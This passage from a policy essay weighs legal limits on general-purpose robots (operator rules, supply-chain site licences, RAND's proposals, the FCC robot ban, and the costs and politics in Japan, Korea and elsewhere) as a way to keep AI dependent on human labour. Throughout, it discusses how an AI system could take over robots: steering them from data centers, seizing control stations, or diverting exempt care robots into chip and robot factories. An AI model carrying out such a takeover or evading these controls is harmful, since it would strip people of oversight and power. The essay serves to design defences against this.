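Lawmakers could set the number of robots per operator. The earlier tax example assumed a robot could do a full-time job for 3 million yen a year, compared with 4.6 million for an employee. The table adds the operators' pay, assuming the robot works at half a person's speed and so needs two shifts to do the same work. It leaves out the costs of offices and equipment.

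| Robots per operator | Operators in Manila | Operators in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.2 million yen | 8.6 million yen |
| Ten | 3.1 million yen | 3.6 million yen |

A one-to-one rule would therefore make robots too expensive for most ordinary jobs unless the operators worked abroad. Hiring abroad would ease Japan's labor shortage, but Japanese inspectors could not check on the operators. Inspectors would also have trouble telling whether an operator was steering the robot or the robot was steering itself. Senator Edward J. Markey plans a bill on where remote staff for driverless cars may work, how much communication delay is allowed, and what qualifications the staff need, according to his office. A law for care robots would have to settle similar questions, such as whether someone in Manila needs a Japanese care qualification to lift a patient in Osaka.

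A second option is to ban the use of recordings for training. Robots would improve more slowly, and companies such as 1X and Telexistence would lose part of their reason to offer the service. Companies would still have to keep some recordings, with restricted access, for accident investigations. The ban would also come late. The AI Robot Association has already published 5,025 hours of its data, which cannot be withdrawn, and 1X now trains NEO partly with a model built on AI video generation, which reduces the need for operators' recordings.

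Robots could also be built with too little onboard computing power to run AI, but this wouldn't be enough to keep people in control, because an AI system could control them from a data center. RHP Friends relied on an outside computer in this way. Its own computer was too weak to track the bed, so it sent camera data over Wi-Fi to a desktop computer that did the tracking. The connection was poor at first, possibly because up to 200 spectators had phones and other devices with them, and the robot lost track of the bed until the team moved an access point closer.

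Weak onboard computers would help only if the robot also accepted commands only from an approved control station, for instance by checking a cryptographic signature. The robot would then stop whenever the connection failed. Humanoids would be affected most, because they need fast onboard computing to stay upright, while a wheeled robot can stand still. An AI system that broke into the control station could also still send commands to the robot.

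A cable to an operator in the same room would be harder to bypass, provided the robot had no wireless parts. It would rule out operators in Manila, operators working from a hospital bed, and shared night cover. But a care worker could still protect her back by steering a lifting robot from the bedside.

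## Could limits cover the AI supply chain and exempt care and household robots?

A robot that repairs chip-making machines makes AI less dependent on human labor, while a robot that washes people in a care home mostly just helps those people. Lawmakers could therefore restrain robots only in the AI supply chain, meaning the mines, chip factories, data centers, power plants and robot factories that AI systems need to run and grow. Care homes, shops and households could still buy any robots they wanted.

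Japan would lose much less output under this kind of limit than under a general one. The ministries want 2.21 million of their 10 million robots to work in small-batch manufacturing, and many of those factories have little to do with AI. Even if a law kept robots out of every small-batch factory, Japan would lose only about 1% of its output in 2040, with no loss in care, compared with 4.8% if it had none of the 10 million robots. Both figures assume, as before, that each robot does half of one person's job.

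But the law would also protect people much less if an AI system could redirect the exempt robots to supply-chain work. The table shows the worst case, in which the system could use all of them to build more robots. Japan's planned robots stand in for the world's, and their number doubles every year.

| Where the law allows robots | Robots in 2040 | Output lost | Extra years of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
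| Almost nowhere | 100,000 | 4.7% | 6.6 |
| Care only | 700,000 | 4.5% | 3.8 |
| Everywhere except factories | 7.8 million | 1.0% | 0.4 |

Allowing robots everywhere except factories would avoid nearly four-fifths of the cost, but in this worst case it would give up about 95% of the protection. If the exempt robots could never do supply-chain work, the cheapest law would protect people about as well as the most expensive one. An exemption is therefore worthwhile only if something prevents the exempt robots from doing that work.

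### Site, device or use

Lawmakers could list the sites where general-purpose robots may not work. Inspectors could easily find the most important sites, because an advanced chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. The suppliers are harder to list. A firm that makes vacuum pumps for chip factories may sell similar pumps to food processors, and a power station supplies hospitals as well as data centers. A site limit also doesn't restrict a robot until someone brings it onto a listed site.

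A limit on the device would apply wherever the robot went. Limiting strength, the obvious choice, would restrict care before much of the work in a chip factory, because care needs more strength. A small adult weighs 50 kilograms and a full carrier of 25 silicon wafers weighs less than 10, so any robot strong enough to lift a resident out of bed could also lift the wafers.

Limits on hands might separate the jobs better. A robot with padded forearms and no fingers could lift a care home resident but couldn't plug in a cable. A second robot, with weak arms and good fingers, could fold her laundry. A home with 60 residents might keep both robots busy, but an old couple in a private house couldn't, so couples like them would lose most from a rule that split the work this way. The laundry robot's fingers might also be able to plug in cables. A server connector has to go in to within about a millimeter,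 while a towel can be folded with an error of a centimeter, but cameras and better software can partly make up for an imprecise arm.

The third possibility is to license particular uses, so that a robot may do laundry but not assemble motors. This would cost the economy least, because factories and care homes could use the same mass-produced model. It would also be the easiest limit to get around, since only the robot's software and its owner's honesty would keep it from forbidden work.

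### RAND's rules for risky robots

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues use all three kinds of limit in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025), a paper for RAND, an American research organization. They worry mainly about hijacking. In one of their examples, hijacked robots, vehicles and drones carry explosives to oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while other driverless vehicles block the roads. They come closest to the question of physical dependence when they add that trained people might be too scarce to repair the damage if robots had taken over much of that work.

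Their rules are stricter for more capable robots and more sensitive places. A robot vacuum could work in most homes and offices under very few rules. It might face more rules near vulnerable people or on a military base, and it couldn't enter the Oval Office.

They also want designers to specialize robots, giving each one only the abilities its job requires and justifying any extras. A robot that never handles objects shouldn't have hands, and its motors and computer should be no more powerful than its tasks demand. Robots for elder care might have a weaker grip and a smaller range of movement, so that they don't pinch people while lifting them. RAND doesn't discuss it, but a weak grip might have the further benefit of making these robots bad at tightening bolts, even if their forearms were strong enough to lift a resident.

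They worry most about robots that combine high mobility, dexterous hands, and enough onboard computing power to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. They think governments might have to ban such robots in some sensitive places and regulate them carefully elsewhere. They would ban armed versions everywhere outside the military. Governments could also ban fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, unless the benefits justified the extreme risk.

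Several of RAND's example policies apply to software. Robots would run narrow AI designed for their tasks instead of AGI, receive wireless signals only from authorized sources, and take updates only while plugged into an authorized charging station. The ban on AGI could make care robots less useful. A resident might tell a robot that her left shoulder hurts and ask it to come round the other side, and a robot with narrow software might not understand her. RAND would let AGI help write the narrow software under human supervision, which could make up for some of the lost ability.

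The paper doesn't estimate what its rules would cost, but it concludes that "few—if any" comprehensive restrictions would avoid endangering economic competitiveness. The abilities that make a robot useful are also what an attacker would want. Vermeer and colleagues expect some manufacturers to obey the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, and they doubt that inspectors could keep up with the number of robots. They still want governments to start now, while designs are easy to change.

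### The American ban on new foreign robots

The United States already has a regulatory limit on mobile robots, though for a different purpose. On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that threatens national security. New models on the list can't get the authorization that most electronic devices need before import or sale. The FCC had received the security agencies' determination the day before, and the law required the commission to act on it (FCC, 2026).

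According to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, a robot is an advanced robotic device if it meets all of these conditions:

- It can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground.
- It works at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, following commands or its own sensors.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking or ground station.
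- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its navigation, data collection or remote operation.

The software can run on the robot or somewhere else, and the definition includes the weights of AI models. The rule therefore still applies to a robot whose AI runs in a data center.

The exclusions cover regulated medical devices, including surgical robots, artificial limbs, walkers and wheelchairs, as well as fixed robots for industrial or medical use. The category also excludes connected road vehicles, trains, drones and underwater vehicles, though foreign drones have a separate entry on the list.

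Some robots that American workers assemble still count as "foreign-produced." To count as domestic, a robot must come from a factory in the United States, and domestic parts must make up more than 65% of the cost of its components, rising to 75% in 2029. The rule treats every foreign country alike, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* explains that most observers think it is aimed at China.

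The government mainly fears interrupted supplies, spying and foreign control of the robots. Manufacturers can ask the Department of War for an exemption, but they must submit a plan to build or expand production in the United States. The first exemptions, in September, went to four Husqvarna lawn mowers, as Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026) reported. By November 20, the FCC had exempted 71 companies that make drones, routers, robots or power inverters. In return, they promised to invest $4.4 billion and create 4,700 jobs, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

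### Turning it into a safety rule

A rule meant to keep AI dependent on people could not be based on where robots come from. The FCC's rule allows a humanoid built in an American factory with American parts, however dexterous it is. The exemptions would also have to change, because a promise to build a robot factory in Ohio now counts in a company's favor, and robot factories are among the first places a safety rule would restrict.

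The definition would need a test for arms and hands. Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds* notes that it now includes robot vacuums. Machines without arms and hands, such as robot lawn mowers, can't repair a power station. Excluding them would lower the rule's cost and give inspectors fewer robots to check.

The rule would also have to cover existing models. The FCC's fact sheet (2026) says that shops may keep importing and selling any model the agency has already authorized, and that the federal government may buy and use whatever it likes. The number sold is not limited, so a manufacturer could supply a million copies of an already authorized humanoid. In a separate waiver, the FCC (2026) lets these older robots receive software updates until at least January 2029. The updates are meant to keep the robots working and secure, but a safety rule would also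 have to check whether an update enabled a robot to do a new job.

The exclusion for medical devices could exempt care robots, but it could also exempt robots that end up doing other work. American regulators decide whether a product is a medical device largely by what its maker intends it to do, and they already class powered patient lifts as medical devices. The maker of a humanoid that lifts patients might get it classed the same way. The exclusion would then apply to the robot itself, and nothing in the FCC's rule would stop its owner from using it in a factory. A safety rule could limit the exemption to robots designed so that they can't do other work, or to robots assigned to a named care home.

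### Robots already in chip factories

The FCC's rule soon ran into trouble in the AI supply chain. Intel uses thousands of small robots to make chips, according to WinFuture's *Intel warnt* (2026). They carry silicon wafers, containers and supplies between machines, which helps keep the factory clean (Tom's Hardware, *Intel asks FCC for waiver to buy foreign robots*). They do one kind of work, so a law on general-purpose robots wouldn't cover them.

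Intel also wasn't sure that the FCC's rule covered its automated guided vehicles, but it asked for a waiver on October 16 as a precaution. It had used such vehicles for more than 20 years, knew of no proven American alternative that met its needs, and thought that replacing them would take years. EconoTimes' *FCC Grants Intel One-Year Waiver for Specified AGVs at U.S. Semiconductor Facilities* (2026) reports that the FCC granted the waiver six days later. Intel may keep using and servicing the vehicles for one year, and may make specified changes to them. The FCC wanted to avoid "potential disruptions" to chipmaking for Intel's customers, according to Collins (2026), in *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices*.

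A limit on the AI supply chain would face the same pressure, probably from more companies. Chip makers can show that a stopped production line harms the whole economy, while a care home that can't get a laundry robot has much less influence. The government might exempt the factories and restrict the homes, which is the opposite of what safety requires. The FCC also narrowed its restrictions on power inverters, which convert current from solar panels and batteries for the grid, less than a month after introducing the restrictions, according to *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (Casper, 2026).

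Companies plan to bring robots with hands into these places. GlobalFoundries plans to test Atlas, and Foxconn, which assembles servers for Nvidia, said in 2025 that it planned to use humanoids at its Houston plant. A site limit would be easier to pass before such factories reorganize their work around the robots.

Data centers might lose little by keeping human technicians. In an invented example, a server earns $20 an hour and breaks down twice a year. A robot on site would fix it in one hour, while a technician would need six. The robot would save ten hours of lost income a year, or $200, on a server that earns about $175,000. It would also save some wages, but most of an AI data center's costs are for chips, buildings and electricity. Its owners could probably bear the cost of a limit on robots more easily than care homes could.

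### How exempt robots could weaken the limit

The exempt robots would make all robots cheaper. As an illustration, if manufacturing costs fell by 20% each time total production doubled, going from 100,000 robots to 700,000 would cut the cost of each one by almost half. Meeting Japan's care target alone would therefore cover much of the cost of factories, motors and hands that manufacturers could later use for other robots. Care and household robots would also supply training data. Folding shirts may help an AI model learn to grip, pull and recover from mistakes, although it doesn't teach a robot to replace a pump in a chip factory.

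Ordinary commerce would move some exempt robots into places the exemption doesn't cover. When a chain of care homes goes bankrupt, it sells its equipment, and a factory short of workers might buy the robots. A company that owns both care homes and factories could move robots between them without a sale. These transfers would probably be gradual and leave some paperwork.

A takeover through the network could be sudden. According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the security agencies' determination cites a case in which someone gained remote access to thousands of foreign robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000. The case shows that one intruder can reach a whole fleet of household robots, and exempt robots would probably share software in the same way. It doesn't show that the intruder could have made the robots do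 useful work together.

The fewer people AI still needed, the more easily captured robots could keep it running. If 700,000 care robots were as able as people and worked day and night, they could do the work of 2.1 million people. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people, far more than the robots could replace. But if single-purpose machines had already cut that number to a few thousand, the robots could easily replace the rest. The exemption for care robots would therefore become more dangerous as ordinary automation of the supply chain advanced, even if nobody bought another care robot.

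The captured robots would also be in the wrong places and would wear out. An AI system would have to move them from nursing homes in Osaka to chip factories and power stations, train them for the work, and keep them repaired. If robots lasted five years and the AI took eight to restart production of robot motors and hands, the robots would wear out before it could replace them. This is the best reason to think the table's worst case is too pessimistic, and it suggests the limit on factories that make robot parts should be at least as strict as the one on chip factories.

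### Which defenses are worth having

Licenses for sensitive sites look more practical than licenses for every robot. Japan alone has about 11,000 special nursing homes, and inspectors couldn't watch what each of their robots did all day. They could much more easily check the leading chip factories and large data centers for robots that shouldn't be there. RAND's doubts about inspecting huge numbers of robots apply less to this kind of limit, but they would apply again if the limit covered thousands of suppliers.

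A register of robots would help stop people from diverting exempt robots to prohibited uses. Each exempt robot could have a serial number, a named owner and a permitted address, and the owner would have to report a sale, much as with a car. RAND also proposes fitting robots with receivers for keep-away radio signals and beacons that broadcast their location and activity. The proposal is meant to prevent collisions and protect vulnerable sites such as oil refineries, but a chip factory could use the same signal to keep out care robots. A company that ignored these rules would risk a fine, but an AI system that had taken control of a robot's software could ignore the signal unless the receiver cut power to the motors through a separate circuit.

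Governments could control key parts too. *Covered List Roundup*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, describes how the FCC has begun to do something similar with electronics. Since October 13 the FCC has refused to authorize certain devices that contain processors or similar components from companies on its list, and within two weeks it had barred two products over parts from a Huawei subsidiary. Wiley warns that firms have no central list of the companies whose parts will lead to a refusal. For robots, governments would control the hands and the compact motors and gears in the joints. A government could allow enough of these parts for the exempt robots and their repairs, but it would have to know how long the robots last. Otherwise it would either leave care homes with broken robots or allow extra spares that would be used to build new ones.

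Lawmakers could also make a human operator a condition of the exemption, though remote operation has weaknesses of its own.

Governments could also set a minimum number of workers at sensitive sites, in addition to regulating the robots. Japan already sets minimum staffing for its nursing homes. A similar rule for chip factories, power stations and robot-parts factories would also limit replacement by single-purpose machines, which no definition of a general-purpose robot covers. If the rule kept 100,000 people in jobs that machines could each do for 1.6 million yen a year less, the difference in the earlier tax example, it would cost 160 billion yen a year, or less than 0.03% of Japan's output.

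The minimum would be useless if those people only watched machines that could run without them, because AI would then depend on them legally but not physically. For the minimum to work, they would have to do tasks that no machine on the site could do, such as replacing worn parts. The owner would have to leave those tasks unautomated for years while rivals abroad automated theirs.

Chipmaking has fewer such rivals than most industries. Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, China and Japan make most of the world's chips, so a limit on robots in chip factories would need agreement from fewer governments than a limit on all robots. It would also shift the burden of going without robots. Old people in Japan could have care robots, while South Korea, which depends heavily on chip exports, would have to keep finding workers for its chip factories.

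## Who would bear the costs, and would voters accept them?

A limit on general-purpose robots would hurt frail older people mainly from the 2030s on, when robots may become able to lift and wash them. How much they lost would depend on who did the work instead. If care homes paid enough to attract more staff, taxpayers and people who pay insurance premiums would bear the cost. If they didn't, relatives would have to do more, and old people with no relatives would go without that care.

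### Relatives who give unpaid care

In 2022, 3.646 million people in Japan had a job and also cared for a family member, according to the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute. Another 106,000 quit their jobs to provide care that year, half of them in their 40s and 50s, The Japan News reported. Of the 487,000 who quit for this reason in the five years to 2012, only 123,000 had since found a new job, according to The Japan Times (2014). Women made up about 80% of those who quit in those five years, the health ministry found, and about three-quarters in 2022.

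Japan's economy ministry expects family care to cost the country more than 9 trillion yen a year by 2030, Asia Business Daily reported. Most of this comes from carers who stay in their jobs but get less done. Robots could recover only part of it, since a robot in a care home doesn't help a woman who looks after her father in his own house unless it enables the care home to admit him.

By the earlier estimates, robots might fill between 40,000 and 544,000 care posts in 2040. Suppose Japan banned the robots and couldn't fill the posts any other way, and each empty post made one relative give up a job. At the 2022 ratio of women to men, between 30,000 and 410,000 women would stop working, along with a third as many men. Employers could do little to prevent this. They can offer leave and shorter hours, but the Daiwa Institute of Research points out that employees will still struggle to combine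 work and care without care services.

South Korea's figures are less direct. Its statistical office counted about 1.2 million married women aged 15 to 54 in 2024 who had left work for family reasons, and only around one in 20 of them said they had left to care for a relative. The count leaves out women over 54, whose parents are more likely to need care. Ryu and Kim (2022) followed Korean women over several years and found that caring for a parent cut their chance of having a job by 5.4 percentage points. The effect was clearest among women with no more than a high-school education and those who lived with their husband's parents.

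Women in Seoul who leave work take an average of 48 months to find another job, and men take 20, according to the Seoul Foundation of Women and Family. Those averages include people who left to raise children.

Women also do most of the paid care work across the OECD, according to The Asia Business Daily's *9 Out of 10 Care Providers Are Women* (2025). If robots were restrained, these workers would keep hurting their backs, but a labor shortage would give them a stronger case for higher pay.

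### Higher wages and lower profits

Restraint would help some workers, and the production function from the growth estimates gives a rough idea of how much. Take the earlier case in which half of Japan's 10 million planned robots have arms, so that restraint costs 2.4% of output. Those robots would increase the labor supply by 3.6%. In this model, pay per worker moves in line with output divided by the total labor of people and robots:

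1.024 ÷ 1.036 = 0.988

Wages would be about 1.2% lower with the robots than without them, so keeping the robots out would be worth about 70,000 yen a year to the average Japanese worker. The owners of robots, buildings and other machines would forgo about 19 trillion yen a year, before subtracting what the robots cost.

The workers' gain might not last. Without restraints on robots, firms might have put up more buildings and bought more machines for the robots to work with, and wages would then eventually have recovered. The gain also varies widely around the average, because a robot that stacks shelves competes with shop assistants but hardly at all with nurses.

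Stephen Holmes, a law professor at New York University, thinks democracy is at stake as well as pay. In *The AI curse*, he argues that the powerful accepted democracy partly because they needed ordinary people to work, fight and pay taxes. AI could weaken democracy by making elites less dependent on other people, even if it made no one useless. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, expects that if machines did all the work, institutions would cope at first but slowly decay, because people with no labor to withhold couldn't defend them. On this view, dependence on people's physical work protects workers from employers and governments as well as from AI. Neither writer wants to stop the technology, though. Holmes would rather give the public a claim on the wealth it creates.

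The table gives the likely effects in Japan in the late 2030s, on the same assumptions about robots.

| Group | Cost or gain from restraint | Political weight |
|---|---|---|
| Frail older people | Less help with lifting, washing and toileting | Low on their own, high if other older voters take their side |
| Relatives who give care | Lost jobs and free time if posts stay empty | Numerous but unorganized |
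| Care workers | More back pain, perhaps better pay | Numerous, with weak unions |
| Small firms | Higher wage bills, some closures | High, through chambers of commerce and farm cooperatives |
| Rural areas | Fewer shops and services | High, because rural votes count for more |
| Taxpayers | Roughly 15,000 to 25,000 yen of lost revenue per adult each year | Everyone pays, but few would notice |
| Migrants | More jobs | None in national elections |
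| Robot makers | Lost sales and data | High, because they are few and organized |
| Other workers | About 70,000 yen more a year each, at least at first | High only where unions are strong |

Rural voters have a large advantage in elections to Japan's upper house, where a vote in the least populous district counts about three times as much as one in the most populous.

### Costs that voters would see

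People aged 65 or over make up about 35% of Japanese adults. In the 2021 lower-house election, turnout was 71% among people in their 60s and 37% among those in their 20s. Older voters also have less to gain from restraint, since they have fewer years of life to protect. The frailest often can't get to a polling station, but people in their 60s know they may soon need care, and many have a parent who already needs it.

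These voters would find it nearly impossible to recognize a successful limit. Suppose it lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe by half a percentage point, enough to repay the cost of many of the limits considered earlier. In 199 cases out of 200, its only effect would be that people had fewer robots, and in the remaining case they wouldn't know that it had saved them.

Governments get little credit for preventing more familiar disasters. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

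Voters would see the costs of limits on robots, and might also blame the limits for problems they hadn't caused. The Japan News reported that a record 784 Japanese care providers went bankrupt, closed or suspended operations in 2024, when no law limited robots. If the same number closed under a restraint law, opposition politicians could visit them and say that robots would have kept them open.

### What people think of care robots

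Japanese people seem fairly willing to accept care robots. In a 2013 government survey, about 65% said they would like their carers to use robots if they needed care, and about 60% would want to use them when caring for someone else. Europeans were much more hostile. In a 2012 European Commission survey, 60% wanted to ban robots from the care of children, old people and people with disabilities. Both surveys are old, and few respondents had seen a care robot.

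Europeans view machines more favorably in other workplaces. In a survey the Commission published in 2025, more than 60% viewed robots and AI at work positively, although 84% said AI there needed to be managed carefully. Many Europeans might therefore support limiting robots in care homes while accepting them in factories. Such a limit would deny old people the benefits of robots while still allowing robots into some of the sites that matter most to AI's independence.

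### Support for slowing AI

American polls show broad support for slowing AI. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67% of respondents favored a pause, until stronger rules are in place, on systems that can outperform people at most tasks, and 16% opposed it. In a March 2026 survey by Blue Rose Research, 57% thought AI was advancing too fast and 2% thought it was advancing too slowly.

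In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules. Common Dreams reported a Data for Progress poll in which 68% of likely voters supported the proposal and 25% opposed it, with support at 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans. The bill hasn't become law, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described its prospects in Congress as unclear. The poll is also weak evidence of how people would view a limit on robots, because *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence by a system's cognitive abilities or its capacity to disempower humanity, so a robot that only carries boxes wouldn't count.

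Support for a ban falls when voters have a milder option. In a June 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 66% of likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards and 21% preferred an outright ban on more powerful systems. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% chose a temporary ban. Voters would probably also prefer safety rules for robots to a cap. The polls also didn't test whether people would still support restrictions if they had to give something up. Someone who favors a pause on AI might think differently if it left nobody to help her mother to the toilet at night.

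### Why Americans oppose data centers

Opposition to data centers shows that the public will try to block AI infrastructure when it can see the costs. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of respondents to a March 2026 survey opposed building one locally, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant.

Their reasons had little to do with AI taking over. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centers use, mainly water and energy, and others mentioned pollution, traffic and higher bills. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) supports this reading. Opposition in its surveys rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, while people's views of AI in general hardly changed. (Its figures are lower than Gallup's partly because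 a quarter of the people surveyed took neither side.)

Politicians responded quickly. New York's governor imposed a statewide moratorium in July, and Texas's governor paused new grid connections a few weeks later, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026). But the unions whose members build data centers want the work and are increasingly at odds with white-collar workers.

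A humanoid robot in a chip factory doesn't use a noticeable amount of water or raise anyone's electricity bill, so neighbors have little reason to object to it. Campaigners for restraint might do better to push for rules on robots and minimum staffing in the permits that data centers already need. Residents who complain that data centers bring few permanent jobs could support such rules even if they have no opinion about AI takeover.

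### The strike over Atlas

South Korea has had the clearest test of whether workers can keep humanoids out. In January 2026, Hyundai Motor Group presented the production version of Atlas, a humanoid made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics. It plans to use the robots from 2028, first at a plant in the US state of Georgia and later at other plants. The plan sent Hyundai's shares to record highs, according to Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026). Hyundai's Korean union responded that "not a single robot" could enter a workplace without its agreement, The Korea Times (2026) reported.

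The union then made guaranteed employment part of its annual wage demands. In June, more than 86% of its roughly 40,000 members voted to strike (Lee Min-hyung, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, 2026). Partial strikes began in July. *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (2026), a report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, called them the first in the world's car industry over humanoid robots. But robots may not have been the main issue. Financial News' *Hyundai Motor labor and management reach tentative wage agreement after 111 days* (2026) attributes the strikes to disputes over bonuses, the retirement age and members dismissed for earlier union activity.

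Hyundai workers struck for 60 hours, including the union's first full-day strike in ten years. The company lost production of about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). In the August agreement, the company raised monthly base pay by 100,000 won, added bonuses and shares, and promised to hire 500 production workers by the end of 2028 and share information about new technology. The union agreed that robotics was essential to the company's survival. The reported terms don't include a veto over Atlas or a guarantee of jobs. Members approved the deal with 61.55% of the vote (Choi, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor*).

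The 500 jobs alone wouldn't keep the workforce at its current size. If members' careers last 35 years and their ages are evenly spread, about 1,700 will retire during the year and a half of planned hiring. The new workers would replace fewer than a third of them, so Hyundai could make room for robots without dismissing anyone. A strike in Ulsan also couldn't directly stop Hyundai from using Atlas in Georgia.

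Hyundai can also afford to pay for its workers' consent. The group has announced plans for 25,000 Atlas robots. If each did half the work of an employee who costs 120 million won a year, they would save 1.5 trillion won a year before the cost of the robots, or about 38 million won per union member. Hyundai and the union are already considering fixed monthly salaries to protect workers' income as automation spreads, according to *Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test* (Lee Min-hyung, 2026).

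Unions are therefore unreliable allies for people who want restraint for safety reasons. They can delay robots and make them more expensive to introduce, but they have good reason to accept a deal that protects their members. If Hyundai paid its car workers generously to leave, for example, the payments would not make an AI system any less independent of them.

### What would make a limit last?

Compensation could reduce opposition from the people who lose most. Japan pays employees on family care leave 67% of their wages, but for at most 93 days, while care often goes on for years. If the 106,000 people who gave up their jobs to provide care in 2022 had earned 4 million yen each, paying them at that rate for a year would have cost about 280 billion yen. Many others would also claim the money, so the cost would be higher. Compensation also can't provide help where nobody is available to give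 it.

Exempting care robots from the limit would end opposition from nursing homes, the opponents voters sympathize with most, although the exempt robots could weaken the limit. Chip makers and robot companies would still oppose it and could warn of lost exports, but they would campaign without nursing homes as allies.

An expiry date might persuade hesitant legislators to vote for a limit, because it could end without another fight. But if a ten-year law passed in 2028, legislators would have to renew it in 2038, when robots might be able to do far more for care homes and factories, and pressure to let the law lapse would be strongest. Robots might also be able to do far more for AI by then, so the law might finally be useful. A law that stayed in force unless parliament repealed it would be safer, though harder to pass.

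A visible accident could quickly create support for rules, but not necessarily the right ones. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended the company's permits that month, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis a year later. Waymo, a competitor, continued operating and expanded. If a care robot dropped a resident, lawmakers would probably demand better care robots and ignore chip factories.

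Even a disaster may not produce a lasting limit on a technology. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations, and it shut the last of them in 2023. Japan, where the accident happened, stopped all its reactors for a time but has since restarted some. Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement and a Green party that kept pressing the issue. Japan imports most of its energy, so giving up nuclear power cost it more.

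### Japan, Korea, the EU and China

A broad limit on robots would probably be harder to sustain in Japan than in any other democracy. Its voters are old, only about 16% of its workers belong to a union, and labor shortages are already familiar. Even the left-wing magazine Jacobin, in *We Need to Move Beyond Robot Doomerism* (2026), uses Japan Airlines' plan to load cargo with humanoids to argue for putting robots to public use.

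A restraint law would increase Japan's need for foreign workers, giving voters who dislike immigration a reason to oppose the law even if they also distrusted AI. Sanseito, which campaigned on the slogan "Japanese First", won 14 seats in the 2025 upper-house election. The ruling Liberal Democrats promised stricter treatment of foreigners who break the rules, and their coalition agreement with the Japan Innovation Party called for a population strategy with numerical targets for foreign residents. The Communists put more weight on migrants' rights. The government still plans to admit many more foreign workers.

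South Korea has strong unions in its big factories, and a law in force since March 2026 widened their right to strike over business decisions that affect working conditions. Care workers have much less power. Korean politics might therefore slow the adoption of robots in car plants while allowing them in nursing homes, which is close to what a limit on the AI supply chain would require. The limit would be weakest in chip factories, because the economy depends heavily on their exports.

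In the European Union, a limit on robots would be slow to pass and to repeal because most EU laws need a proposal from the Commission, a majority in the Parliament, and the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. Workers also have some control within firms. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the elected works council to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behavior, which could include robots with cameras. Like the Hyundai union, councils may accept such robots in return for better terms.

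China's leaders don't need to win elections, so they could keep an unpopular limit for decades or abandon it overnight. They still worry about public anger, and the government waited until 2025 to start raising retirement ages that dated from the 1950s. China's leaders are now promoting robots, and a limit would become likely only if they believed the machines threatened their own control. Foreign governments would struggle to tell whether Chinese factories were obeying it.

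### If a rival refuses to join

Restraint would lose some support if a rival country refused to join in, though perhaps less than its opponents claim. In a survey by America's New Majority Project, a partisan polling group, the share of Americans who wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33% after they considered the threat of China taking the lead, and 74% didn't trust China to comply with an agreement to limit AI. But two-thirds still didn't choose the fastest option, and in a 2024 poll that TIME reported, a large majority of voters were skeptical of racing China without limits on AI at home.

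Those Americans weren't thinking about their own jobs or their parents' care. Workers in exporting industries may react more strongly. In January, Hyundai's union insisted on a say over every robot, but by August it had agreed that the company needed robotics to survive. If Chinese carmakers used humanoids and Korean ones couldn't, the union's members could lose their jobs to Chinese workers and robots instead of to Hyundai's Atlas robots.

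Care homes don't face this kind of competition, because a nursing home in Osaka can't lose its residents to one in Shanghai. But if China refused to limit its robots, the case for limiting Japanese care robots would be weaker, since residents would give up the same help for a smaller gain in safety. They could also watch videos of Chinese robots doing the work.

The Sanders and Casar bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. A robot agreement could include a similar commitment and take effect only when the other main producers joined. Governments could then promise voters that their factories wouldn't be the only ones going without robots. But this would also let any of those producers block the limit by staying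 out, and China, which installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, would gain the most from doing so.
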